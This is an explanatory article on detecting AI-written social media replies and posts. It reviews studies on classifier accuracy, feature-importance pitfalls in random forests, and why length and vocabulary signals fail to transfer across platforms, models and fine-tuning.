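Detectors can also be adjusted for length. Ozaman shortened many of the human training passages to typical machine lengths and cut some passages of both kinds to short excerpts. At the default threshold, this reduced the share of 50-word human excerpts flagged from 26.9% to 13.2%. Adding a separate threshold for each length reduced it to 1.3%, while the detector still caught 67.3% of 50-word machine excerpts. Most of the reduction came from the thresholds, which gave a false positive rate of 1.5% and caught 79.4% of machine excerpts without the length-matched training.

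## A test on X, Bluesky and Reddit

Most of the evidence so far comes from essays, articles and reviews. Pagan and colleagues applied the same simple statistics to short replies on three social platforms. They wanted to know whether language models can stand in for people in social science simulations, which requires replies that resemble real ones. They tested the resemblance with classifiers because researchers usually ask people whether a text seems human, and people overlook many differences.

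### The replies and the models

They took 20 replies from each of several hundred writers:

| Platform | Source | Writers | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A dataset of tweets and replies | 250 users | 5,000 |
| Reddit | r/politics, a forum about US politics | 492 users | 9,840 |
| Bluesky | BluePrint, a dataset of Bluesky posts | 59 clusters of similar accounts | 1,180 |

Nine models then wrote one-sentence replies to the same posts, imitating these writers. All nine are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Eight are small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the ninth is Llama 3.1 70B. Four are base models (two versions of Llama, one of Mistral, and Apertus), and the other five had further training, mostly to follow instructions. Each prompt included a persona description that GPT-4o had written from the writer's earlier replies.

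Pagan and colleagues then tried to make the replies more human, a process they call calibration. They added information to the prompt step by step and finally fine-tuned the models on real replies.

### How detectable the replies were

To measure detectability, the researchers trained BERT, a neural language model from 2018, to distinguish human replies from machine replies, using equal numbers of each. They tested it on replies it had not seen and averaged the results of three runs. When the machine replies were generated with persona prompts, BERT's accuracy was at least 85% for every model on every platform.

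Calibration lowered this, but not every step helped:

| Step added | Change in BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Persona description | Little change, sometimes a slight rise |
| Ten of the writer's earlier replies | Down about 2 to 6 points |
| Related earlier posts by the writer | Down about 2 to 10 points |
| Fine-tuning | Mixed, with large rises for some base models |

With the best combination for each model, detection accuracy was typically about 10 points lower than with persona prompts alone. For the base models, which were the hardest to detect, accuracy was mostly between 75% and 85%. The 70-billion-parameter model was no harder to detect than the small ones.

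In a final step, each model wrote 20 candidate replies to every post, and a second classifier picked the one most likely to pass as human. This typically lowered BERT's accuracy by another 5 to 10 percentage points. The paper's headline figure of 70–80% presumably includes this step, because the figures without it are higher.

Replies were hardest to detect on X and easiest on Reddit. The amount of training data can't explain why X was hardest, because BERT did better on Bluesky, which had less than a quarter as many replies.

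These results are good evidence that short replies contain enough information to distinguish these models from people. But 75% accuracy is far too low for judging individual writers. If the errors fell equally on both groups, the classifier would flag a quarter of human replies. BERT was also trained on labelled replies from the platform, and apparently from the same model it was tested on. Moderators rarely have such data.

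Replies that were harder to detect also differed more in meaning from what the real person had written. On a scale where 1 means the same content, the median similarity on Reddit fell from 0.25 to 0.20 with the best prompts. This matters for simulations, but a spammer doesn't need to reproduce what a particular person would have said.

### Which features ranked highest

To find out which properties gave the machine replies away, Pagan and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the verdicts of many decision trees, on features that people can interpret:

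- **Length and form:** word count, character count, average word length, variation in sentence length, and counts of punctuation marks, capital letters, mentions, hashtags, links and emoji
- **Word choice:** counts of transition words, superlatives and hedging words
- **Variety:** type-token ratio, the number of repeated three-word sequences, and word entropy as the perplexity proxy
- **Tone:** sentiment scores and a toxicity score
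- **Grammar:** clauses per sentence, estimated as the number of commas plus one

Most of these need only a short script, but the toxicity score comes from a neural classifier. The features that stood out on each platform were:

| Platform | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | Word count, average word length, perplexity proxy | Average word length, type-token ratio, word count |
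| X | Hashtags, emoji, perplexity proxy | Average word length, toxicity, capital letters |
| Reddit | Perplexity proxy, word count, average word length | Average word length, toxicity, perplexity proxy |

Before calibration, toxicity was also among the top features on all three platforms for nearly every model. After calibration, average word length came first everywhere, and the perplexity proxy remained important only on Reddit.

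The rankings also varied between models, so a ranking averaged over nine models may not describe any of them very well. On X, hashtags mattered most for the instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Mistral, while Qwen differed from the other models in its use of emoji.

Pagan and colleagues conclude that calibration teaches models a platform's conventions, such as when to use hashtags, but leaves differences in vocabulary and tone. This is plausible, and a separate analysis of 194 topic and emotion categories offers some support. On X, the number of categories that often differed between human and machine replies fell from about 15–20 to seven, which still included positive emotion. The ranking's value as further evidence depends on what "importance" measures.

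### How a random forest assigns importance

Pagan and colleagues do not name their importance measure, but they describe one of their forests as having 100 "estimators", the software library scikit-learn's term for trees. If they used the library's default importance measure, the scores are Gini importances. *Intervention in prediction measure* defines Gini importance as the total decrease in impurity from splitting on a feature, averaged over all the trees.

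Impurity measures how mixed a group is. If a share *p* of the replies in a group are machine-written, its Gini impurity is 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.5 for an even mix and 0 if all the replies are of one kind. Suppose a tree starts with 100 human and 100 machine replies:

1. It first splits them by word count. The 100 longer replies include 80 machine ones, and the 100 shorter replies include 20. Each group has an impurity of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The impurity has fallen from 0.50 to 0.32, so word count receives a credit of 0.18.
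2. It then splits the longer replies by average word length. The 50 with the longest words include 48 machine replies, and the other 50 include 32. The average impurity of these two groups is 0.27, down from 0.32. Only half of all the replies are involved, so average word length receives half of the decrease, or about 0.026.
3. Dividing by the total gives importances of 88% for word count and 12% for average word length.

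The second split adds to its feature's importance without changing any classification. Machine replies are the majority on both sides of the split, so with or without it, the tree classifies all 100 longer replies as machine-written and is right 80% of the time. A feature's importance therefore doesn't measure its detection rate, or even how much it improves detection.

Importances are also relative, so they don't show how accurate the forest is. Unless the user limits their growth, scikit-learn's trees keep splitting until every group is all human or all machine. The credits in a tree then always add up to the starting impurity, even if the features are nearly useless. The scikit-learn guide *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)* recommends checking the forest's accuracy before interpreting its importances. Pagan and colleagues give no accuracy for their forest,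 so word entropy could rank high whether the forest is right 60% or 90% of the time.

This affects comparisons of importance before and after calibration. Suppose hashtags have 25% of the importance on X, emoji 20%, average word length 15% and everything else 40%. If calibration makes hashtags and emoji almost uninformative, and each falls to 3%, the combined share of the other features rises by 39 percentage points. If they divide that increase in proportion to their original shares, average word length rises from 15% to about 26%, even though the words in the machine replies are no longer than before. Pagan and colleagues acknowledge that the increase is relative to the other features, but readers could easily misread their result as showing that calibration makes word length more revealing.

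Finally, a feature's importance has no sign, so a high rank for word count doesn't show whether machine replies were longer or shorter than human ones. This matters here because the models had to write one sentence, and the paper mentions no such limit for the human replies. On Reddit, where people can write several paragraphs, the machine replies may well have been shorter. On Bluesky, where posts are short, the difference could be small or reversed. If it was reversed, word count could rank high on both platforms for opposite reasons, and a threshold taken from one would fail on the other.

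### Features with many values get extra credit

Gini importance favors features that can take many different values, because a tree can split them in more places and one of those splits is more likely to fit by chance. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) demonstrated this with simulated data in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*. They tried to predict a coin-flip outcome from five features, none of which were related to it. One feature was continuous and the others had between two and 20 categories. A fair measure would have scored all five equally, but Gini importance strongly favored the continuous feature and those with many categories.

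The scikit-learn guide has a similar example that uses passenger data to predict who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. The developers added a column of random numbers, and Gini importance ranked it among the most important features. The forest had memorized its training data perfectly and classified 81% of new cases correctly.

The guide's alternative is permutation importance, which is how much the accuracy falls when a single column of new data is shuffled. Shuffling the random numbers barely changed the accuracy, so their importance was close to zero, as it should be.

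If Pagan and colleagues used Gini importance, this bias would raise the ranks of average word length, word entropy and toxicity, which can take very many values. It would lower the ranks of hashtags and emoji, since most replies contain few or none. The high rank of hashtags and emoji on X is therefore fairly convincing.

Average word length also ranks first after calibration, but that result is less convincing. As the machine replies become harder to distinguish, more of the splits fit noise, and features with many values, such as this one, get most of the credit for those splits. A real difference is likely, given the earlier evidence that models use longer words, but the ranking exaggerates it by an unknown amount.

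Links could exaggerate it too. The features include link and mention counts, which suggests that links and usernames stayed in the text. The forest could therefore be using average word length partly to detect them.

### Features that measure the same thing

Many of the features overlap. Word count, character count, punctuation count and word entropy all rise with text length, and the type-token ratio usually falls. In short replies with few repeated words, word entropy is almost exactly the logarithm of word count. Average word length is roughly character count divided by word count.

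Overlap between features can make each one look less important than it is. If several features contain the same information, trees split on different ones in different places, which divides the importance among them. *Importance measures derived from random forests (2021)* shows that completely redundant features can be expected to share their group's importance equally, so features in larger groups have lower scores.

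Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, give a formula for permutation importance in a simplified case. Two features each have a correlation of *r* with the outcome and a correlation of *c* with each other:

importance of each = 2 × (*r* / (1 + *c*))²

If *r* is 0.5 and the two features are uncorrelated, each has an importance of 0.50. If *c* is 0.9, each feature's importance falls to 0.14. A third feature that is unrelated to the other two and has a correlation of only 0.3 with the outcome has an importance of 0.18, so it ranks above both even though it is a weaker predictor than either.

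Toxicity may have ranked higher because it has no close substitute in the list, while length has at least four. The separate ranks of word count, character count and word entropy could understate how much length as a whole contributed.

Overlap can also make a useless feature look important. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) simulated 12 features, four of which were strongly correlated with one another. One of those four had no effect of its own on the outcome, but the forest often used it in place of the features that did. Permutation importance greatly overestimated the correlated features compared with uncorrelated ones with the same effects.

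These two findings are compatible because Gregorutti and colleagues compare features that predict the outcome equally well on their own, while the simulation compares features with the same direct effect. Together, they mean that a correlated feature's rank can make it look more or less important than it is. *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance (2020)* adds that, even in a simple linear case, two trees can divide importance between the same correlated features very differently. Averaging over many trees reduces this variation.

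This doubt applies most to the perplexity proxy result on Reddit. Word entropy takes more distinct values than word count, so a forest could rank it higher even if repetition did not help identify who wrote the reply. Pagan and colleagues interpret the Reddit ranking as a sign of differences in "linguistic complexity and response elaboration", but a difference in length alone could produce the same ranking.

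*The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* points out that whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants to detect machine replies doesn't need to know whether entropy is a substitute for length. The question matters for claiming that machines have a less varied vocabulary, or for using the same feature on a platform where lengths differ.

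Researchers could settle the matter in two ways:

- **Keep one feature from each group.** In scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, a forest classifies tumors with 97% accuracy, yet shuffling any single feature lowers its accuracy by at most 1.2 points. After the developers kept just one feature from each correlated group, accuracy was still 97%. For the replies, this could mean dropping word entropy and seeing whether accuracy falls.
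- **Shuffle within groups.** The 2008 simulation study proposes shuffling a feature only among cases with similar values of the features it overlaps with. Shuffling word entropy only among replies with the same number of words would leave length intact, so any fall in accuracy would come from repetition.

Pagan and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers could try both.

### What the countable features do show

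The experiment with 20 candidate replies is the best evidence that these features carry real information. A random forest chose among the replies using the same countable features, and the chosen replies were then harder for BERT to detect, even though BERT works from the text itself. The countable features must therefore overlap with whatever BERT uses.

The features don't account for all of BERT's accuracy, because it never fell to 50%. The experiment also tested all the features together, so it can't show how much each one contributed.

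The rankings show that the most revealing features vary by platform and prompt. Hashtags and emoji led on X but not elsewhere, and they lost their lead when the prompts improved. The rankings are not enough to show that word entropy works on Reddit and fails on X. Researchers would need its accuracy or AUROC on each platform, preferably among replies of equal length.

### How far the platforms can be compared

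The three samples differ in more than the platform. All the Reddit replies come from one forum about politics, so the results may reflect how people argue about politics as much as how they write on Reddit. Toxicity might matter less in a gardening forum, where people have less reason to insult each other. The X sample includes only users with at least 20 replies in the test data, and they may write differently from people who reply less often.

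On Bluesky, each "writer" is a cluster of users. *Predicting Social Media User Actions (2025)*, which uses a version of BluePrint with 25 clusters, reports that the dataset's creators combined each user's posts, quotes and replies into one numerical representation, then grouped users with similar representations. Another version of *BluePrint (2025)* divides about 1.47 million posts into only two clusters. On X and Reddit, a model imitates one person, but on Bluesky it receives a persona description and style examples drawn from many people, so it has no single style to copy.

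Bluesky also opened to the public only in February 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release, so some of its "human" replies may be machine-written. This would make the two groups look more alike than they are, but nobody knows by how much.

The choice of models also limits the test. They date from 2023 to 2025, most are small, and none is a leading commercial chatbot. *Beyond pass or fail (2026)*, a study with more than 3,800 human judges, found that people had more trouble identifying replies from GPT-5 than from GPT-4. But when the models acted as judges, GPT-5 was better than GPT-4 at telling human and machine replies apart. Replies from newer models may therefore fool people more often but still differ from human replies in ways that software can detect. The study does not show whether those differences include word counts and word lengths.

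### Later tests

Pagan and colleagues posted their paper on 6 November 2025 and a revised version on 25 November. There doesn't seem to be a journal version or a published replication of the rankings.

The closest independent test covers only X. For *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026) collected English and German replies to political tweets from the first half of 2023. They showed the model Qwen3 8B three of a user's earlier exchanges and had it reply to a fourth tweet. They tested the model with this prompt alone and after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples. They then used a tree-based classifier to predict whether each reply came from a person, the prompted model or the fine-tuned one.

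These are the F1 scores of the best classifier. Random guessing among three equal groups would score about 0.33.

| Source of the reply | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Prompted model | 0.80 | 0.83 |

This supports the finding that replies from prompted models on X are fairly easy to detect. It also suggests that features that take little compute can be quite effective. A classifier that used only weighted counts of individual words scored 0.78 for the prompted model in English and 0.83 in German.

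Fine-tuning consistently made replies more human-like for Münker and colleagues but had mixed effects for Pagan and colleagues. The comparison isn't exact, because Pagan and colleagues fine-tuned models that already had style examples and related posts in their prompts. Münker and colleagues also removed exchanges containing links, so links can't explain their results. Their features included the type-token ratio and readability scores, but they did not rank individual features, so their results can't confirm the earlier rankings of average word length or word entropy.

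## Why the same measure separates authors on one platform and not on another

Pagan and colleagues found that the most revealing features changed from platform to platform. This can happen even if the machine replies are the same everywhere, because detection depends on how they differ from human replies, and people write differently on different platforms.

### Gap and spread

Suppose a chatbot's replies average 35 words on every platform, with a standard deviation of 10. Human replies have the same standard deviation, but their average depends on the platform. How well word count separates the two groups then depends on the gap between the averages divided by the spread. If both groups follow a bell curve:

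AUROC = Φ(gap / (spread × √2))

Φ is again the share of a bell curve below a given point. The √2 appears because AUROC compares two random replies, and the difference in their lengths varies more than either length does. Where people average 20 words, the gap is 15 words and the AUROC is Φ(1.06), or 0.86.

A moderator on that platform decides to flag every reply longer than 30 words, and moderators on two other platforms copy the rule:

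| Average human reply | AUROC | Human replies flagged | Machine replies flagged | Machine replies caught if the threshold is reset to flag 5% of human ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 0.86 | 16% | 69% | 44% |
| 35 words | 0.50 | 69% | 69% | 5% |
| 50 words | 0.14 | 98% | 69% | 0.1% |

On a platform where people's replies average 35 words, the same as the machine's, the rule of flagging long replies flags 69% of the human ones, and word count is no better than guessing. Where people average 50 words, the machine's replies are shorter than theirs, so word count is as informative as on the first platform, but a moderator has to flag short replies instead of long ones.

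Resetting the threshold on posts known to be human brings the false positive rate back to 5%, but it can't restore a difference between human and machine scores that has disappeared. To check whether the difference has reversed sign, the moderator also needs machine-written posts from the same platform.

How well a measure separates two groups of authors depends as much on how widely it varies within each group as on the gap between their averages. Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Social Simulacra in the Wild*, compared two weeks of text from Reddit and Moltbook, a copy of Reddit whose members are AI agents. Comments averaged 74 words on Moltbook and 45 on Reddit. Comment length varied so much that this 29-word gap was only 0.13 standard deviations, which implies an AUROC of 0.54. If the standard deviation had been 10 words, the same gap would have implied an AUROC of 0.98. Average word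 length differed by just 0.7 letters, but this was 0.70 standard deviations, which implies an AUROC of 0.69.

Post lengths don't follow a bell curve, so similar averages can hide a difference. Posts averaged 224 words on Moltbook and 230 on Reddit, yet the best single length cut-off would correctly classify about 64% of an equal mix of posts from the two platforms. This could happen if, for example, people wrote many very short posts and a few very long ones, while agents stayed closer to the middle.

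### Character limits and reply customs

A strict character limit can nearly close the gap in word count between machine and human posts. With words averaging 5.1 letters, as in the machine reply about the bus route, 140 characters hold about 23 words. A chatbot that averages 35 words elsewhere would have to write much less, bringing it close to people who average 20. The limit also makes post lengths vary less, so a gap of a few words could be more informative than elsewhere.

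Twitter doubled its limit from 140 to 280 characters in 2017, so a length threshold fitted before the change could have failed afterwards, even on the same platform.

Customs affect length even without a strict limit. Agents on Moltbook and people on Reddit both write less when they reply, but the average Reddit comment is about a fifth as long as the average Reddit post, while the average Moltbook comment is a third as long as the average Moltbook post. A length threshold chosen for comments would therefore work poorly for posts, even on the same two platforms.

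### How much people's language differs between platforms

The largest comparison of human comments suggests that the platform matters less than one might expect. *The Evolution of Language in Social Media Comments* (Di Marco, Loru and colleagues, 2024) analyzed about 300 million English comments from Facebook, Twitter, YouTube, Voat, Reddit, Usenet, Gab and Telegram. It combined each user's comments and measured vocabulary size, how often words repeated and how well gzip compressed the text. The distributions of these measures had similar shapes on all eight platforms.

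In the PNAS version of *Patterns of linguistic simplification on social media platforms over time*, Di Marco, Loru and colleagues conclude that platforms "only partially influence" the complexity of comments. They put more weight on a general trend toward simpler language online.

However, distributions with similar shapes can still have averages different enough to make a threshold fail. The charts of vocabulary size use logarithmic scales that run into the thousands of words, so 20 and 35 appear close together. The researchers also removed common words, links, hashtags and emoji before counting words, and hashtags and emoji were among the features that distinguished machine replies from human ones on X. The data also differ in period and subject, which further complicates the comparison. Three-quarters of the comments come from Facebook pages about news, the Usenet data end in 2005 and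 the Reddit data begin in 2018.

The study also shows that human writing on a platform changes over time. The number of distinct words per comment fell over the years on Facebook, Usenet and Voat but rose on Twitter and YouTube. Twitter's higher character limit may explain part of its rise. Nearly all the comments predate ChatGPT, so machine-written text can't have caused these changes. A threshold fitted to old human posts can therefore become outdated even if chatbots stay the same.

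When Di Marco and colleagues shuffled comments randomly among users, the users' scores varied less, so some of the variation comes from lasting differences between people. Joining many posts from one account averages out the differences between those posts but doesn't remove the differences between writers.

### Topic

Goyal and colleagues compared five communities with the same name on both platforms: consciousness, philosophy, technology, trading and offmychest, where people share personal troubles. The gap, averaged over all the features, was about 0.30 to 0.33 standard deviations in technology and offmychest, and 0.25 to 0.30 in consciousness and philosophy. They suggest that philosophical subjects lead people to write abstractly, as the agents do regardless of subject.

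These differences in overall size are modest, but the features responsible for the gap also changed. In technology, the gap came mainly from readability and complexity, while in offmychest it came mainly from the agents' lack of emotional language and words such as "I". A detector based on word length would probably do better in technology, and one that counts "I" in offmychest.

### How far models adapt to a community

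The invented example assumes that the chatbot writes the same way everywhere. If models imitated each community well, the gap would close on every platform.

In *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 3,677 Reddit posts and 1,094 YouTube captions. The texts came from communities associated with lower socioeconomic status, such as forums about poverty, or higher status, such as forums about sailing. The researchers gave Gemma 3, Mistral Small, Qwen3 and GPT-5 the first 25 words of each text to complete, then used 94 features to compare the completions with what the person had written.

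The models adapted only slightly, even when asked to keep the style of the opening. When the prompt named the writer's socioeconomic status, the models exaggerated the difference in word length, using shorter words than lower-status communities and longer words than higher-status ones. On Reddit, Gemma and GPT-5 wrote about twice as much as people did with every prompt.

All four models also had a lower type-token ratio than people on Reddit. Text length may explain part of this, because the paper describes no correction for it. Under Heaps' law with β = 0.8, doubling a text's length lowers its type-token ratio by about 13%.

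These results support treating the machine average as roughly fixed across communities on one platform. They are weaker evidence about differences between platforms, because the human communities were quite similar. One readability index, which approximates a US school grade, averaged 7.2 for the lower-status posts and 7.4 for the higher-status ones. A model that doesn't reproduce such a small difference may still make tweets shorter than Reddit posts, as the models in Alsadhan's study did. Fine-tuning on a community's posts can also change the machine average, as the next section explains.

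### When a classifier learns the platform

Goyal and colleagues trained classifiers to tell Moltbook texts from Reddit texts. The best one combined word frequencies with measures of style and was 95.2% accurate. With the style measures alone, a tree-based classifier reached 90.8% and a linear one 83.8%. The tree-based classifier's advantage suggests that some of the signal lies in combinations of features, or in middle ranges that a single threshold can't isolate.

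The researchers also trained the best classifier on four communities and tested it on the fifth. Accuracy ranged from 89.2% for trading to 95.3% for technology, so the classifier did not depend much on topic.

All the machine texts came from Moltbook and all the human texts from Reddit, so the classifier could have learned to recognize either the author or the platform. Goyal and colleagues describe it as a detector of Moltbook versus Reddit. Hiding words such as "moltbook" and "agent" lowered the accuracy of a word-frequency classifier by only half a percentage point, so it wasn't relying on those words, but it could still have used other habits particular to Moltbook.

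The classifier may also have learned to recognize individual agents. The most active 1% of agents wrote 48% of the Moltbook text, and a third of all agents posted in more than one of the five communities, so an unseen community could contain agents whose writing was in the training data. Agents are easy to tell apart. A separate classifier identified which of 50 agents had written a text 89.6% of the time, compared with 45.8% for 50 Reddit users.

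The difference in word length doesn't depend on a few prolific agents. When the researchers gave every author equal weight, the difference fell only from 0.70 to 0.58 standard deviations in comments and rose slightly in posts.

A cleaner test would train a detector on human and machine posts from one platform and test it on both kinds from another. MultiSocial, a benchmark with posts from five platforms, has suitable material. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (Xia, Stańczak and Roth, 2026) lists it among the benchmarks on which trained classifiers consistently outperform statistical detectors such as Binoculars. That comparison of accuracy doesn't show how well either type of detector transfers between platforms.

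### Feature-based detectors outside their benchmark

In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) tested feature-based classifiers on benchmarks the classifiers had not been trained on. PAN CLEF contains essays, news and fiction. COLING covers more genres, including text from Reddit, Wikipedia and scientific papers. Ghostbuster contains essays, news and creative writing.

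The type-token ratio (TTR) behaved much like word count in the invented example. Machine text had the higher ratio in one benchmark and the lower ratio in another, and in the third there was no difference:

| Benchmark | Human words | Machine words | Human TTR | Machine TTR | Human TTR adjusted to machine length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAN CLEF | 695 | 575 | 0.555 | 0.590 | 0.58 |
| COLING | 260 | 238 | 0.626 | 0.608 | 0.64 |
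| Ghostbuster | 587 | 476 | 0.494 | 0.494 | 0.52 |

The last column is a rough estimate from Heaps' law with β = 0.8. Length seems to explain more than half of the gap in PAN CLEF and to hide a gap in Ghostbuster. But the sign of the gap still differs between PAN CLEF and the other two after the adjustment, so length isn't the only cause.

Word entropy also changed direction. It was slightly higher for people in PAN CLEF and slightly higher for machines in the other two. Reading ease was more consistent, with machine text harder to read in all three. This fits the longer words on Moltbook, because the formula depends on sentence length and syllables per word. The direction of the difference may carry over better for word length than for vocabulary.

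Classifiers trained on PAN CLEF did poorly on COLING. The F1 score of XGBoost, a tree-based method, fell from 96.9 to 67.2. The other three methods scored between 74.9 and 76.6, down from at least 95.5.

Even these scores overstate how well the classifiers work. About 63% of the COLING test texts are machine-written, so a program that always answers "machine" would have an F1 of 77, and none of the four classifiers scored higher than that.

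Classifiers trained on COLING scored 78 to 83 on PAN CLEF, about as well as on COLING. Pudasaini and colleagues suggest that COLING's more varied training data may have made them more robust. But a classifier that always answered "machine" would score about 78 on PAN CLEF, so most of these classifiers had learned little that helped there.

In a sample of 10,000 COLING test texts, the best classifier trained on COLING caught 98% of the machine texts but also flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human ones. The classifier had an F1 of about 80 despite this false positive rate of 74%.

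The classifier wrongly flagged some human texts partly because its most important feature was the number of paragraphs. The human texts it recognized as human had a median of 17 paragraphs, while the machine texts it caught and the human texts it wrongly flagged both had a median of one. Since most social media posts are a single paragraph, such a classifier would probably flag a large share of human posts.

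In one case, combining the best single classifier trained on PAN CLEF with the three others raised the average F1 on Ghostbuster from 64.0 to 94.6. The paper gives no separate Ghostbuster scores for those three, so the improvement may come from the combination or from one of them transferring well on its own.

### Does lexical richness carry over?

The best evidence for a signal that works across genres comes from El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*. They measured 284 features in texts from 30 models and 10 types of text. The models received the first 30 words of a human text and continued it. The researchers then tested whether a linear classifier could separate the continuations from human writing.

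The results below are macro F1 scores, which average the F1 for human text and the F1 for machine text, so a detector that always answers "machine" scores badly.

| Domain | Trained on the same domain | Trained on the nine others |
|---|---|---|
| r/changemyview (debate on Reddit) | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| ELI5 (explanations on Reddit) | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| WritingPrompts (stories on Reddit) | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.80 | 0.78 |
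| TLDR news | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| ROCStories (short stories) | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Scientific writing | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Average of all ten | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The average AUROC fell much less, from 0.986 to 0.964, so misplaced thresholds probably caused most of the loss. Resetting them on a few labelled texts might recover much of it. Text length probably contributed too. The three domains with the largest falls, which include TLDR and ROCStories, differ from the others mainly in features such as word and character counts.

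To find out which features mattered, El Attar and colleagues removed one group of features at a time and retrained the classifier. With all domains and models mixed, removing the three features they call lexical richness lowered macro F1 from 0.83 to 0.69. Removing any other group lowered it by no more than 0.015. When the classifier was tested on a new domain, removing lexical richness lowered performance in all ten cases, by between 2 and 28 percentage points.

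On four further domains, with text from GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the classifier scored 0.81 using all 284 features and 0.89 using only the three richness features. Many of the other features therefore lowered the score.

#### The three richness features

The three features are the type-token ratio, lexical density (the share of words that are nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs) and the number of words in a text that occur nowhere else in the data split.

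A text's unique-word count depends on the collection as well as the text. Suppose a reply about a bus route mentions "Tannery Lane". In a collection of 1,000 posts, "Tannery" may occur only once and count as unique. In a collection of 100,000, somebody else will probably mention it, and the same reply will get a lower score. The researchers counted unique words separately in each split, and the training split had 343,000 texts compared with about 60,000 in the test split, so the feature has a somewhat different meaning in training and testing.

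A moderator with a single suspicious post can't use this feature without a reference collection, and the score depends on which collection they choose. The feature is better suited to studying a large set of posts.

The benchmark's design may also make human text look richer. Several models can continue the same opening, but only one human text does, so an unusual word suggested by the topic is more likely to recur among the machine texts than among the human ones. Human writers would then score higher even if their vocabulary were no more varied.

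The researchers removed the type-token ratio, unique words and lexical density together, so the results don't show how much the ratio contributed. A linear classifier gives each feature a single weight, so it can't treat a high ratio as a sign of machine writing in one domain and human writing in another. If the ratio changes direction between domains, as it did for Pudasaini and colleagues, the robust part of the signal more likely comes from unique words or lexical density. The finding therefore isn't good evidence for using the type-token ratio on short replies.

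#### Weak results on dialogue

One of the four further domains, DialogSum, consists of conversations, which are probably the closest match to replies on social media. With all 284 features, the classifier's macro F1 on these conversations was 0.49 for GPT-4 and 0.44 for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 0.98 and 0.99 on CNN news. Its AUROC on the conversations was 0.83 and 0.76, so the classifier had more trouble ranking these texts, and its threshold was also wrong for them.

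Performance also varied widely when both the domain and the model family were new. Over 70 such combinations, macro F1 ranged from 0.34 to 0.87 and averaged 0.60.

A classifier can also fail on the same forum it was trained on. The researchers trained one on continuations of r/changemyview posts and tested it on a separate set of machine-written comments from that forum. The AUROC was 0.55 with text from all the available models and 0.91 when they limited both sets to OpenAI and Llama models.

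### A study that found no universal signal

Xia and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion. They generated scientific abstracts, news, reviews and answers with seven models and six types of prompt. They then trained neural classifiers on one combination of model, prompt and domain, and tested them after changing one of the three.

For each of 80 linguistic features, they calculated the gap between the human and machine averages in the training data and in the test data, then checked whether the change in the gap correlated with the classifier's accuracy. This tests the gap-and-spread model almost directly, although it leaves out the spread.

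In some settings, the correlation was above 0.7 for features such as passive voice. But no feature explained the results in every setting, and Xia and colleagues conclude that there is "no universal linguistic signal". Some of the isolated correlations may be due to chance. With 80 features, about four would pass the usual significance test in any one setting even if none mattered, unless the test corrects for the number of comparisons.

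The two studies conflict less than they appear to. El Attar and colleagues looked for features that help a classifier that uses only countable features, while Xia and colleagues looked for features that explain why neural classifiers fail. Neural classifiers can use information that none of the 80 features capture, so lexical richness could be useful in most domains without explaining their errors.

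Xia and colleagues told the models how many characters to write so that machine texts would match the human ones in length. El Attar and colleagues describe no such matching, so differences in length may have contributed to their strong results for lexical richness. Repeating their test on texts of equal length would show how much of the difference in lexical richness remains.

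## How the model, the prompt and fine-tuning change the signal

The gap between human and machine writing can also change within a single platform. A different model, a different prompt or fine-tuning can shorten the machine posts, remove their emoji or raise their perplexity. A threshold fitted to the old machine posts then fails, much as it would on a new platform.

### Tweets from four models

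Dawkins and colleagues tested this on X. They took 11,000 human tweets, 1,000 on each of 11 disputed topics such as abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine. All date from before March 2022, so few are likely to be machine-written. They then generated 505,159 tweets on the same topics with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 1B. In the main setting, GPT-4o summarized the topic and stance of a human tweet, and each model wrote a casual tweet from the summary. The researchers also fine-tuned all four models on 800 or 2,000 ordinary tweets from 2019 and had them write from the same summaries.

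They compared the tweets using the rank-biserial effect size, which is the chance that a random machine tweet has a higher value than a random human one, minus the chance of the reverse. It is AUROC on a scale from −1 to 1:

effect size = 2 × AUROC − 1

An effect size of 0.60 is therefore an AUROC of 0.80, and 0.08 is an AUROC of 0.54. These are the effect sizes before and after fine-tuning:

| Model | Length in characters | Type-token ratio | Average word length |
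|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.60 → 0.08 | −0.08 → −0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.68 → 0.06 | −0.15 → −0.08 | 0.06 → 0.05 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.79 → 0.02 | −0.47 → −0.07 | 0.18 → −0.01 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.78 → 0.16 | −0.57 → −0.18 | 0.11 → −0.03 |

Unmodified GPT-4o averaged about 210 characters per tweet, compared with 140 for people. For emoji, fine-tuning cut the effect size from 0.92 to 0.05.

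All four unmodified models had a lower type-token ratio (TTR) than people, which Dawkins and colleagues interpret as more repetition, but length could explain most of the difference. Llama 3 8B's tweets were nearly twice as long as the human ones. As a rough estimate, under Heaps' law with β = 0.8, a TTR of 0.90 would fall to about 0.79 at that length, and the model's actual TTR was 0.83. GPT-4o's TTR was 0.90, about the same as people's, although its tweets were also longer. This roughly suggests that its vocabulary may be more varied than theirs at equal length.

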